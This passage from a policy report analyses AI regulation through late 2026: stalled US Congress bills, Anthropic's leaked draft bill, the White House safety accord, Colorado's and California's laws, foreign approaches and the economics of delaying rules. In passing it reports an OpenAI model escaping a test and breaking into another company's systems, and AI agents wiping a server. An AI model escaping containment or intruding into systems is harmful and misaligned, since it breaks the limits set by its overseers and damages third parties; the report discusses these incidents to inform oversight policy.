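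Preemption explains only part of the delay. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the Associated Press surveyed lawmakers in mid-September, members of both parties expected no action. At the time, senators were promoting a bill to require shutdown mechanisms, another to ban superintelligence, and a third on national security and labour protections. None had a date for a vote. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed out that Congress had not finished its work on the budget or election security either.

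Warner's rule fits Congress's general habits, but by then an OpenAI model had already escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, and Congress still had not voted. Either the incident did not alarm lawmakers enough, or alarm is not enough to bring a vote when they disagree about the remedy. The Senate talks support the second explanation, since senators began them with urgency and stopped because they disagreed over the terms.

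Open opposition from the leading developers also does little to explain the September stall. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had just called for the industry to slow down. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that no industry had ever asked him for regulation before. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, welcomed the companies' requests in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) and compared the situation to Congress's failure to regulate social media. But companies that ask for regulation can still disagree with lawmakers about how strict it should be.

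### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

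"Imminent" is a stricter test than the FRONTIER Act's "material". If a model could help a terrorist group develop a weapon over two years, the risk would be material, but a court might well decide that it was not imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft's procedure weak at almost every step. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and the developers they evaluated could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. Commerce would then have to ask a federal court for an order and make its own detailed case. The court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

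Bullock predicted that auditors under this procedure would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available. His criticism seems somewhat overstated, because Commerce would have to prove the danger before the court could block anything. A more serious flaw was the procedure's inflexibility. Commerce could not have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could have strengthened the rules.

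The Senate negotiators' terms would have let the government block a model and left the company to sue, whereas Anthropic's draft would have required the government to sue first. In an emergency, this difference could matter more than the legal test, because it affects whether the model stays available during the case.

Like the July FRONTIER Act, the draft would also have cancelled state frontier laws. It would have gone further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concluded that the draft would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model.

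Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June. Hashim acknowledges that the draft's provisions on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research improved on the FRONTIER Act. He also suggests that Anthropic wanted protection from an executive branch that had targeted it. That concern is reasonable, since a power to block models could be misused against a company that has fallen out with the president. Court review is a sensible safeguard against such misuse, but it is possible without banning federal safety standards or giving up state laws.

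*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the criticism put Anthropic on the defensive. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### The White House's voluntary route

While Congress argued, President Trump issued an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invited developers, but did not require them, to let federal agencies review new frontier models for up to 30 days before release.

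In September Trump issued another order, and six companies signed an accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

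| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

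A company that misses one of these dates does not break the law, because the pledges are voluntary. The administration could criticise the company publicly or use some unrelated power against it, but the accord itself contains no penalties and gives the administration no order to enforce.

Keeping the promises may not achieve much. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. The last commitment is only an aim. The dates still improve on the September accord, since outsiders can now check whether each company has at least hired an auditor. They cannot tell from this whether the auditor has enough access to find a serious problem.

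### Does the government already approve releases?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) suggest in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the voluntary system is less voluntary than it looks. They write that a bill requiring federal approval before a model's release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. If so, the federal government already controls frontier models in practice, without a statute.

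According to a press release from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Developers who know that Commerce can do this have a strong reason to get its agreement before they release a model.

But the evidence does not establish that the government routinely approves releases. Hashim and colleagues make the point in passing and give no example of a model that waited for permission. Lieu was promoting a bill to require shutdown mechanisms, so he had an interest in showing that existing powers were inadequate. His example also shows the government stopping particular models, not approving every new one. The June order only invited developers to submit their models.

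Most likely, the government can stop some models and developers consult it for that reason, but no general law requires them to wait for an answer. This leaves responsibility unclear. If an agency reviewed a model for 30 days without objecting, and someone then used the model to help attack a power grid, the developer could point to the review and the agency could reply that it never approved anything. A licensing law would at least require a named official to make a decision.

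Export law is also an awkward basis for this kind of control, as Lieu says. It is meant to restrict what reaches foreign countries and foreign nationals, not to judge whether a model is safe for Americans to use.

### Three bills on who tests and who can block

By early December members of Congress had put forward three more ambitious proposals. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and followed it with a discussion draft.

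All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares the proposals, following Hashim and colleagues.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
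| Who can block a release | The federal government | The federal government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When duties begin | No date reported | No date reported | Emergency powers almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months |

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so a slow or undecided regulator would keep it off the market. The SAFE AI Act would instead give the Commerce Secretary the power to block a model, so a release would go ahead unless the Secretary acted in time. Licensing therefore protects better against a dangerous model that officials overlook, but it also lets an understaffed or hostile agency hold up a safe one.

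The choice of tester involves a similar trade-off. Independent organisations can hire specialists and expand more quickly than a government office, but they may go easy on developers who choose and pay them. Government evaluators avoid that conflict of interest, but they would need enough expertise to keep up with the companies, and CAISI would have to grow considerably to put such people inside every major developer. The disagreement between these bills resembles the one that divided the Senate negotiators in September.

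Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would require models to meet government safety standards, whereas the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal standards. It would also require testing before a company used a model internally, as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because a model can cause damage before the public has access to it, as the summer's incidents showed. CAISI could also make companies limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow and keep meaningful human oversight of AI development. In effect, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research. The bill also contains a liability regime, which the other federal proposals on testing had mostly left out.

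In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling," so states could adopt stronger protections. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, also stressed that the bill would let Utah set its own safeguards. Jacobs promises civil penalties for violations.

The weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, most of its duties would not have applied until June 2028. A new regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards, and the EU's experience shows the problems that arise when duties take effect before standards are ready. The emergency power would cover part of the gap, but officials would have to decide when to use it without most of the testing required by the rest of the bill.

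### What the November elections changed

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take over in January 2027. The majority party chairs the committees and largely decides which bills get a vote, so Democrats' proposals will be much more likely to reach the floor. Hashim and colleagues also expect more hearings and subpoenas.

The elections may have helped remove preemption from the leading proposals, but they were probably not the only cause. Hashim had already argued in October that the summer's incidents and warnings from AI companies' employees had made stronger legislation possible. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September had also demanded protection for state laws well before the elections.

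Dropping preemption has not produced broad agreement. Obernolte, who wrote the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. Maloy is the only Republican sponsoring any of the three proposals. Some other Republicans also want legislation. Nathaniel Moran of Texas sponsored the shutdown bill with Lieu and has argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

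Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new majority will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Republicans who want uniform national rules could ask for preemption of state laws in exchange for their support, and Democrats would have to decide how much state law they would give up for a federal power to test and block models.

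## How have US states and other countries handled the same decisions?

US states have passed binding AI rules while Congress has argued over whether to override them, but they have also delayed or weakened some of the strongest ones. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before any of its main duties took effect, and California's governor vetoed a bill on frontier models a year before he signed a milder one. The United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea have each postponed part of the same decisions in a different way. Most of these measures deal with accountability and leave compensation to existing law.

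### Colorado's 2024 law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on how companies use AI to make decisions about people. *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, loan, housing, health care or similar matters. It required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact based on race, age, disability and other protected traits.

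Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. If a company discovered that its system had discriminated against people, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general, who alone could enforce the law. If a company met these requirements, a judge would have presumed that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

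Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed the bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". According to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and of a patchwork of state rules that could hold back innovation. His administration had wanted a task force instead of a law, while the attorney general's office worried that the bill had too few guardrails.

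The bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had worked on identical bills with a Connecticut senator and had not planned for Colorado to act alone. He went ahead even after Connecticut's governor announced that he would veto that state's version.

The duties in Colorado's AI law were due to begin on 1 February 2026. The 21-month lead time was not itself a deferral, but Governor Polis asked industry and others to use it to "fine tune the provisions", as Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports. Companies therefore had little reason to spend money preparing for rules that the governor wanted to change.

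### The delay and the lawsuit

Colorado lawmakers failed to agree on amendments to the state's AI Act in their regular 2025 session. Governor Jared Polis then called a special session and asked for changes that would "reduce the fiscal and negative economic impact". They again failed to agree and instead postponed the application date to 30 June 2026, as Duball recounts in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*. In March 2026, a working group set up by Polis proposed dropping the bias audits and relying on transparency notices.

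On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's 2024 law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI considered the law a violation of free speech because it would force developers to build "state-enforced orthodoxy" about diversity into their products. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, the Trump administration's first court action against a state's AI rules.

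The same day, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines. In their motion, quoted by StateScoop, they noted that lawmakers might soon replace the law. Weiser also said in it that he did not intend to enforce the 2024 law, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules for it. On 27 April a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties for any violation up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI had not yet filed that request, so the protection had no fixed end date.

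The lawsuit probably did less to bring down the 2024 law than this sequence suggests. Polis and the technology industry had wanted to revise the law since he signed it, and his working group released its proposal before xAI sued. Weiser had called the law "really problematic", a remark that xAI used in its complaint, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. But the suit made it riskier for lawmakers to keep its main target, the language on algorithmic discrimination.

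After two years of argument, Colorado's replacement bill passed quickly. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that senators introduced it on 1 May, both chambers had passed it by 9 May, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May.

### What the replacement changed

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences a consequential decision, and it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The table compares the bill with the 2024 text.

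| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Impact assessments | Every year and after substantial modification | None |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | The main reasons, and how the AI system contributed | A plain description of the decision and the technology's role, within 30 days |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | To the extent "commercially reasonable" |
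| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Division of liability between developer and deployer | Not addressed | By relative fault, in discrimination cases |
| Who enforces the duties | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The new duties mostly apply after a decision has gone against someone. Rodriguez, who also sponsored the replacement, defended the bill, arguing that people refused a job or a home "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision" (Colorado Senate Democrats press release, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*). But he admitted that it was less comprehensive than the original and that he was "not happy with that".

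The change to human review could matter a lot in practice. Under the 2024 text, a company could refuse a human review if one was technically impossible or against the consumer's interests. Under the new text, it could argue that reviews cost too much, as an employer that rejects thousands of applicants a week might well do. EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law also exempts many of the organisations likely to use such technology. For example, most health-care providers are exempt except when they make decisions about employment.

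The replacement is, however, more specific about liability than the original law. Polis's March proposal would have held the developer liable when a deployer used the technology as designed, and the deployer liable otherwise. The final text lets a court divide the fault between them. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to, and the technology materially influenced the decision.

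Suppose an employer's hiring tool discriminates against older applicants, and a court awards one of them $100,000. If the court finds the toolmaker 70 per cent at fault, the toolmaker owes $70,000 and the employer $30,000. The new law does not itself make either company liable for the other's share, so if the toolmaker is bankrupt, the applicant may collect only $30,000 unless an existing law makes the employer liable for the full $100,000.

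The replacement also cancels contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Without this rule, a large toolmaker could require every employer that buys its product to pay the toolmaker's legal costs, and the court's division of fault would have little practical effect. A toolmaker that has given its customers the required documentation can still enforce such a term against a customer that misuses the tool.

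These provisions cover only discrimination claims under Colorado law. If a bug causes hiring software to reject a qualified applicant for reasons unrelated to any protected trait, the applicant gets an explanation and perhaps a human review, but no new right to compensation. If the employer withheld the explanation, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but that penalty wouldn't compensate the applicant for the lost job.

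Dropping the impact assessments may also make discrimination harder to prove. The 2024 law would have made deployers analyse the risk of discrimination in writing each year, and a claimant might have obtained those analyses in a lawsuit. Under the replacement, companies must keep records showing they complied with it, such as version numbers and change logs. Those records would help establish which version of a tool rejected someone, but they would reveal much less about whether it was biased.

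California's rules for the same kind of technology also begin on 1 January 2027, but they apply only when the technology substantially replaces a human decision, whereas Colorado's also apply when it guides or assists one (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer whose recruiter properly weighs an AI score alongside other evidence could therefore be covered by Colorado's rules but not California's. Where California's rules apply, they generally give people more protection, because the business must either let them opt out or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

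### Pressure for another delay in Colorado

Weiser's draft rules of 6 October 2026 kept the January date, but his cover letter promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for the duties under the rules to begin at least 12 months after Weiser publishes the final version, or for some other formal grace period. At the same hearing, on 26 October, consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

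The Chamber was right to complain about Weiser's promise, because the promise does not bind him or a later attorney general, and companies will see the final rules only shortly before the law takes effect. But the Chamber's case for another full year is weak, because the remaining duties are mostly notices and record-keeping, and until 2030 the law already gives companies 60 days to correct most violations that are neither deliberate nor repeated.

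In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended because of the xAI case. The suspension had little practical effect at the time, since the old law was gone and the new one had not taken effect. As of 20 November, the January date still stood. If Weiser keeps to what he told the court in April, he will not enforce the new law until his rules are final. The law requires him to finalize them by 1 January.

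### Why California vetoed SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have gone further than any state law on frontier models passed since. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the attorney general and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would have covered accountability, control and part of liability together, although the attorney general, not the victim, would have brought the case.

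Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could create a "false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology". Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.
- It ignored how people used a model, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system while overlooking whether a system handled sensitive data or critical decisions.
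- It lacked a basis in "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

Newsom's first reason, that small models may also be dangerous, supports a wider law better than it supports a veto. The legislature could have regulated large models first and added small ones later. His second reason, which concerns how models are used, is stronger for everyday harms such as biased hiring, where the use matters most, than for the catastrophes that SB 1047 targeted. A model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whatever its developer sells it for.

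Newsom's veto postponed regulation rather than rejecting it. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress failed to act. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a press release from his office that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

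### The frontier laws that passed

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law kept a threshold based on computing power, which Newsom had criticised, but requires the state to review it every year. The larger change was that SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. New York's statute applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

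| | Main duties | Deadline for incident reports | Independent audits | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, incident reports | 15 days | Not required | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, incident reports | 72 hours | Not required | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, plus audits | Not compared here | Every year from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

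The audits address a weakness of the other two laws, under which the public learns about a company's safety practices mainly from the company itself. But an auditor who finds a problem cannot necessarily stop a release. The states still depend largely on developers' decisions, and on whatever powers the federal government uses, to control releases.

The larger gap is compensation, because publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident does not directly compensate a stranger whose server an AI agent wiped. A published framework might help with a negligence claim, since the server's owner could try to show that the developer had skipped a precaution it had promised to take. The prospect of such claims might also discourage developers from promising much in their frameworks.

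### The United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, the British government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI, and ministers had not published one by the end of 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it relies on developers to cooperate. The Law Commission is still reviewing liability.

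Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger package on privacy, but the bill did not become law. The Act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but it left the definition of those systems to later regulations. In a companion document published in March 2023, the government said it expected to need about two years after the Act passed to write them, so the duties could not have begun before 2025.

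The Act never passed because Bill C-27 lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued (its session formally ended). Canada would need new legislation to impose these duties. The prorogation had nothing to do with AI, but the bill had already spent two and a half years in Parliament, and the government elected in April 2025 did not reintroduce it that year. The Act would have punished companies for breaking its rules, but it would not have given victims a new right to compensation.

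South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, to manage the risks of high-impact systems and to provide for human oversight of them. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power have further safety duties. The government then announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year, so the grace period is still running in late 2026.

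Unlike the EU's delay, South Korea's applies only to fines, and companies already have the duties. A company that wants to follow the law knows what to do, and officials can learn from early mistakes before they punish anyone. But a company willing to ignore the law risks little, and it would not risk much more after the grace period, because the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Colorado's maximum penalty is similar, but it applies to each violation and could add up for an employer that failed to notify thousands of applicants.

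### Where the cases differ

Governments postponed different parts of the decision, and some of these delays are easier to reverse than others. South Korea can start imposing fines without changing its law. Once Colorado's law applies and Attorney General Weiser's rules are final, he can enforce it more strictly whenever he chooses. Britain and Canada would each have to agree on the text of a law first. Colorado would also need new legislation to restore the duty of care, because its lawmakers delayed that duty in 2025 and then repealed it in 2026, which was closer to a decision against it than another postponement.

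The reasons also varied. Polis worried about costs and about Colorado acting alone, while Newsom wanted better evidence and a different way of choosing which systems to regulate. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. Federal preemption would have affected only the American cases, and EPIC notes that Polis publicly supported the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which would probably have blocked the law he had signed.

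Compensation received the least attention almost everywhere. Colorado's rules on dividing fault are the main exception, and they help only people who can prove discrimination. The owner of the wiped server would gain no new claim under California's SB 53, South Korea's Act or Colorado's replacement law.

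## When is it reasonable for a government to wait?

A government can reasonably wait if it expects to learn something that could change its decision, if it is willing to act on what it learns, and if the harm in the meantime is small enough to accept. Some of the reasons governments gave for postponing AI rules meet these conditions at least partly. For example, California's governor wanted better evidence, and the EU wanted technical standards. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when such reasons justify a delay.

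### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

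*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the early internet to argue for early safety decisions. The internet's designers wrote the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them. The authorities prosecuted Morris but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and these remained when the internet became commercial. But the early design also made a global network possible, so strict security rules in the 1970s might have prevented a lot of good.

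Some AI decisions are even harder to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall them. A developer can still change or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, so the dilemma is less severe for such models, at least until many businesses depend on them.

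Collingridge advised introducing technologies in small steps and keeping them flexible, so that people could correct mistakes while it was still easy to do so.

### What waiting is worth

The option value of waiting is the expected gain from postponing a choice until one knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for decisions such as whether to clear a forest for farming. A forest left standing can still be cleared later, but clearing it is irreversible. If the owner may later discover that the forest is very valuable, waiting has a benefit that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved.

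Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see how prices move first. Dixit and Pindyck argued that the firm should count this lost option as a cost of investing, so it may be right to postpone even a project that looks profitable. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) showed that the two theories are formally equivalent. In both, the option value is the expected result of choosing after learning the facts, minus the best expected result of choosing without them.

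This theory is easy to misapply to AI. In the forest example, waiting means leaving the forest alone, but when a government waits to regulate AI, companies keep building and releasing models. Option value can therefore support delaying a rule, if the costs of the rule are hard to recover, or delaying the technology, if its damage is hard to undo. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes the same conflict, between the sunk costs of regulation and the "sunk benefits" of avoided damage.

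### A two-year example

Suppose a government is considering a safety rule for some type of AI system. The rule would cost society 10 a year, in whatever unit one likes. There is a probability of 0.2 that the systems are harmful, in which case they cause harm of 40 in each year without the rule. Otherwise they cause none. The calculation also assumes that:

- the systems are either harmful in both years or harmless in both, and nothing after the second year matters;
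- the rule prevents all the harm, and its cost includes everything society gives up, such as useful products that arrive late;
- by the start of the second year the government learns, for certain and for free, whether the systems are harmful, and it learns this whether or not it has adopted the rule;
- a government that waited and learns that the systems are harmful adopts the rule at once, and the rule works immediately;
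- a government that adopts the rule in the first year must keep it in the second (the last row of the table drops this assumption);
- costs in the two years count equally, harm from the first year does not continue into the second, and the government cares only about the expected total.

| Policy | Cost if the systems are harmful | Cost if they are harmless | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act in both years | 20 | 20 | 20 |
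| Never act | 80 | 0 | 16 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Act, then repeal the rule if the systems are harmless | 20 | 10 | 12 |

If the government waits, the expected harm in the first year is 0.2 × 40 = 8. The rule adds an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2 in the second year, because the government adopts it only if the systems are harmful.

A government that ignored the chance to learn would compare an expected cost of 20 for regulating now with 16 for never regulating, and it would never regulate. Waiting to learn more reduces the expected cost from 16 to 10, so the option value of waiting is 6. The whole gain comes in the second year. Without new information, the government's best choice that year is to do nothing, at an expected cost of 8. The information reduces that year's expected cost to 2.

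The result can change if the first year is more dangerous. Let L be the first-year harm when the systems are harmful, and keep the second-year harm at 40. Waiting then costs 0.2L + 2, while acting in both years still costs 20, so acting is cheaper only if L is above 90. If L is 70, the expected first-year harm is 14, which is more than the rule costs that year, but the government should still wait. Acting would commit it to paying for the rule in the second year as well, when the rule would probably prevent no harm.

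Now suppose the government can repeal the rule after a year at no cost, having learned as much as it would have by waiting. Acting first then costs 10 in the first year and an expected 2 in the second, or 12 in total, which is cheaper than waiting if L is above 50. Option value is no longer a reason to wait, because both policies leave the second-year decision open. The government only has to compare the rule's first-year cost of 10 with the first year's expected harm of 0.2L. A government that worries about making a mistake can therefore make its rule easy to repeal instead of postponing it.

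The argument from option value is generally weaker for postponing liability than for postponing strict control, even though a liability rule would prevent only some of the harm a model might cause. A ban on releasing a model deprives society of a useful product even if the model is harmless. A liability rule is much less of a burden in that case, because companies pay compensation only when someone is hurt, though they may still have to buy insurance and legal advice.

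### Learning, early harm and follow-through

If the government learns nothing during the year, waiting has no option value. The government would begin the second year still believing that the probability of harm is 0.2. The expected harm of 8 would still be less than the cost of the rule, so the government would again do nothing. The total expected harm over the two years would be 16, the same as if it never acted.

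Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. That assumption is often wrong for AI. People learn about some risks only when companies deploy a system widely, and a strict ban would prevent that learning. Other information exists only inside companies, and a government could wait for years without seeing it. The government would learn more by requiring companies to report incidents than by waiting.

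*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning by doing and learning by waiting together. In the model, nobody can scale a technology back down once it has grown, and the firm that controls it may not bear all the harm the technology does to society. A cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case result. Under the model's assumptions, it is also the only policy with that result that the regulator would always have reason to carry through. But a regulator would have to be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap.

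Waiting can also give people time to prepare. The EU's delay is easier to defend as time to prepare than as a way of learning about risks, because the standards bodies needed time to finish their work. Similarly, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to add a period of safety research during AI development. In its model, postponing the research is worthwhile only if stronger models would make it more productive and earlier findings would have gone out of date. Even then, the delay leaves the earlier models less well protected.

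Governments face a similar choice about when to act on climate change. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a survey of economic modelling, explains that waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast-approaching tipping points favour early action. Studies with realistic figures typically support a carbon tax soon. AI seems closer to the case for early action, since Bengio and colleagues find that capabilities improve rapidly while evidence about risks emerges slowly. But economists have much better estimates of climate damage than anyone has of damage from AI, so the comparison cannot show how strict an early rule should be.

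The most doubtful assumption may be that the government will act on what it learns. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cites earlier research warning that a delay counts as a real option only if a meaningful decision follows. Suppose the government has only a 50 per cent chance of passing the rule after learning that the systems are harmful. With L back at 40, the cost of waiting rises from 10 to 13, which is more than the 12 for acting first and repealing later. Waiting costs less only if the government is more than two-thirds likely to pass the rule.

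Governments may also fail to repeal rules they no longer need. If the chance of repeal were also 50 per cent, acting first would cost 16, and waiting would again cost less. The comparison depends on whether a government is more likely to fail to add a rule it needs or to fail to repeal one it doesn't. Congress passed nothing after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, while Colorado's legislature repealed the state's duty of care before it took effect. Two cases are not much evidence, but they suggest that AI rules may be easier to remove than to add.

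### How much evidence should come first?

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious harm. Their report, which drew on more than 100 experts, makes no specific policy recommendations.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should require before acting on AI risks. In the 2024 essay *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other academics argued that policymakers should pursue "highly committal policy" only if the risks meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before acting can make that evidence harder to get.

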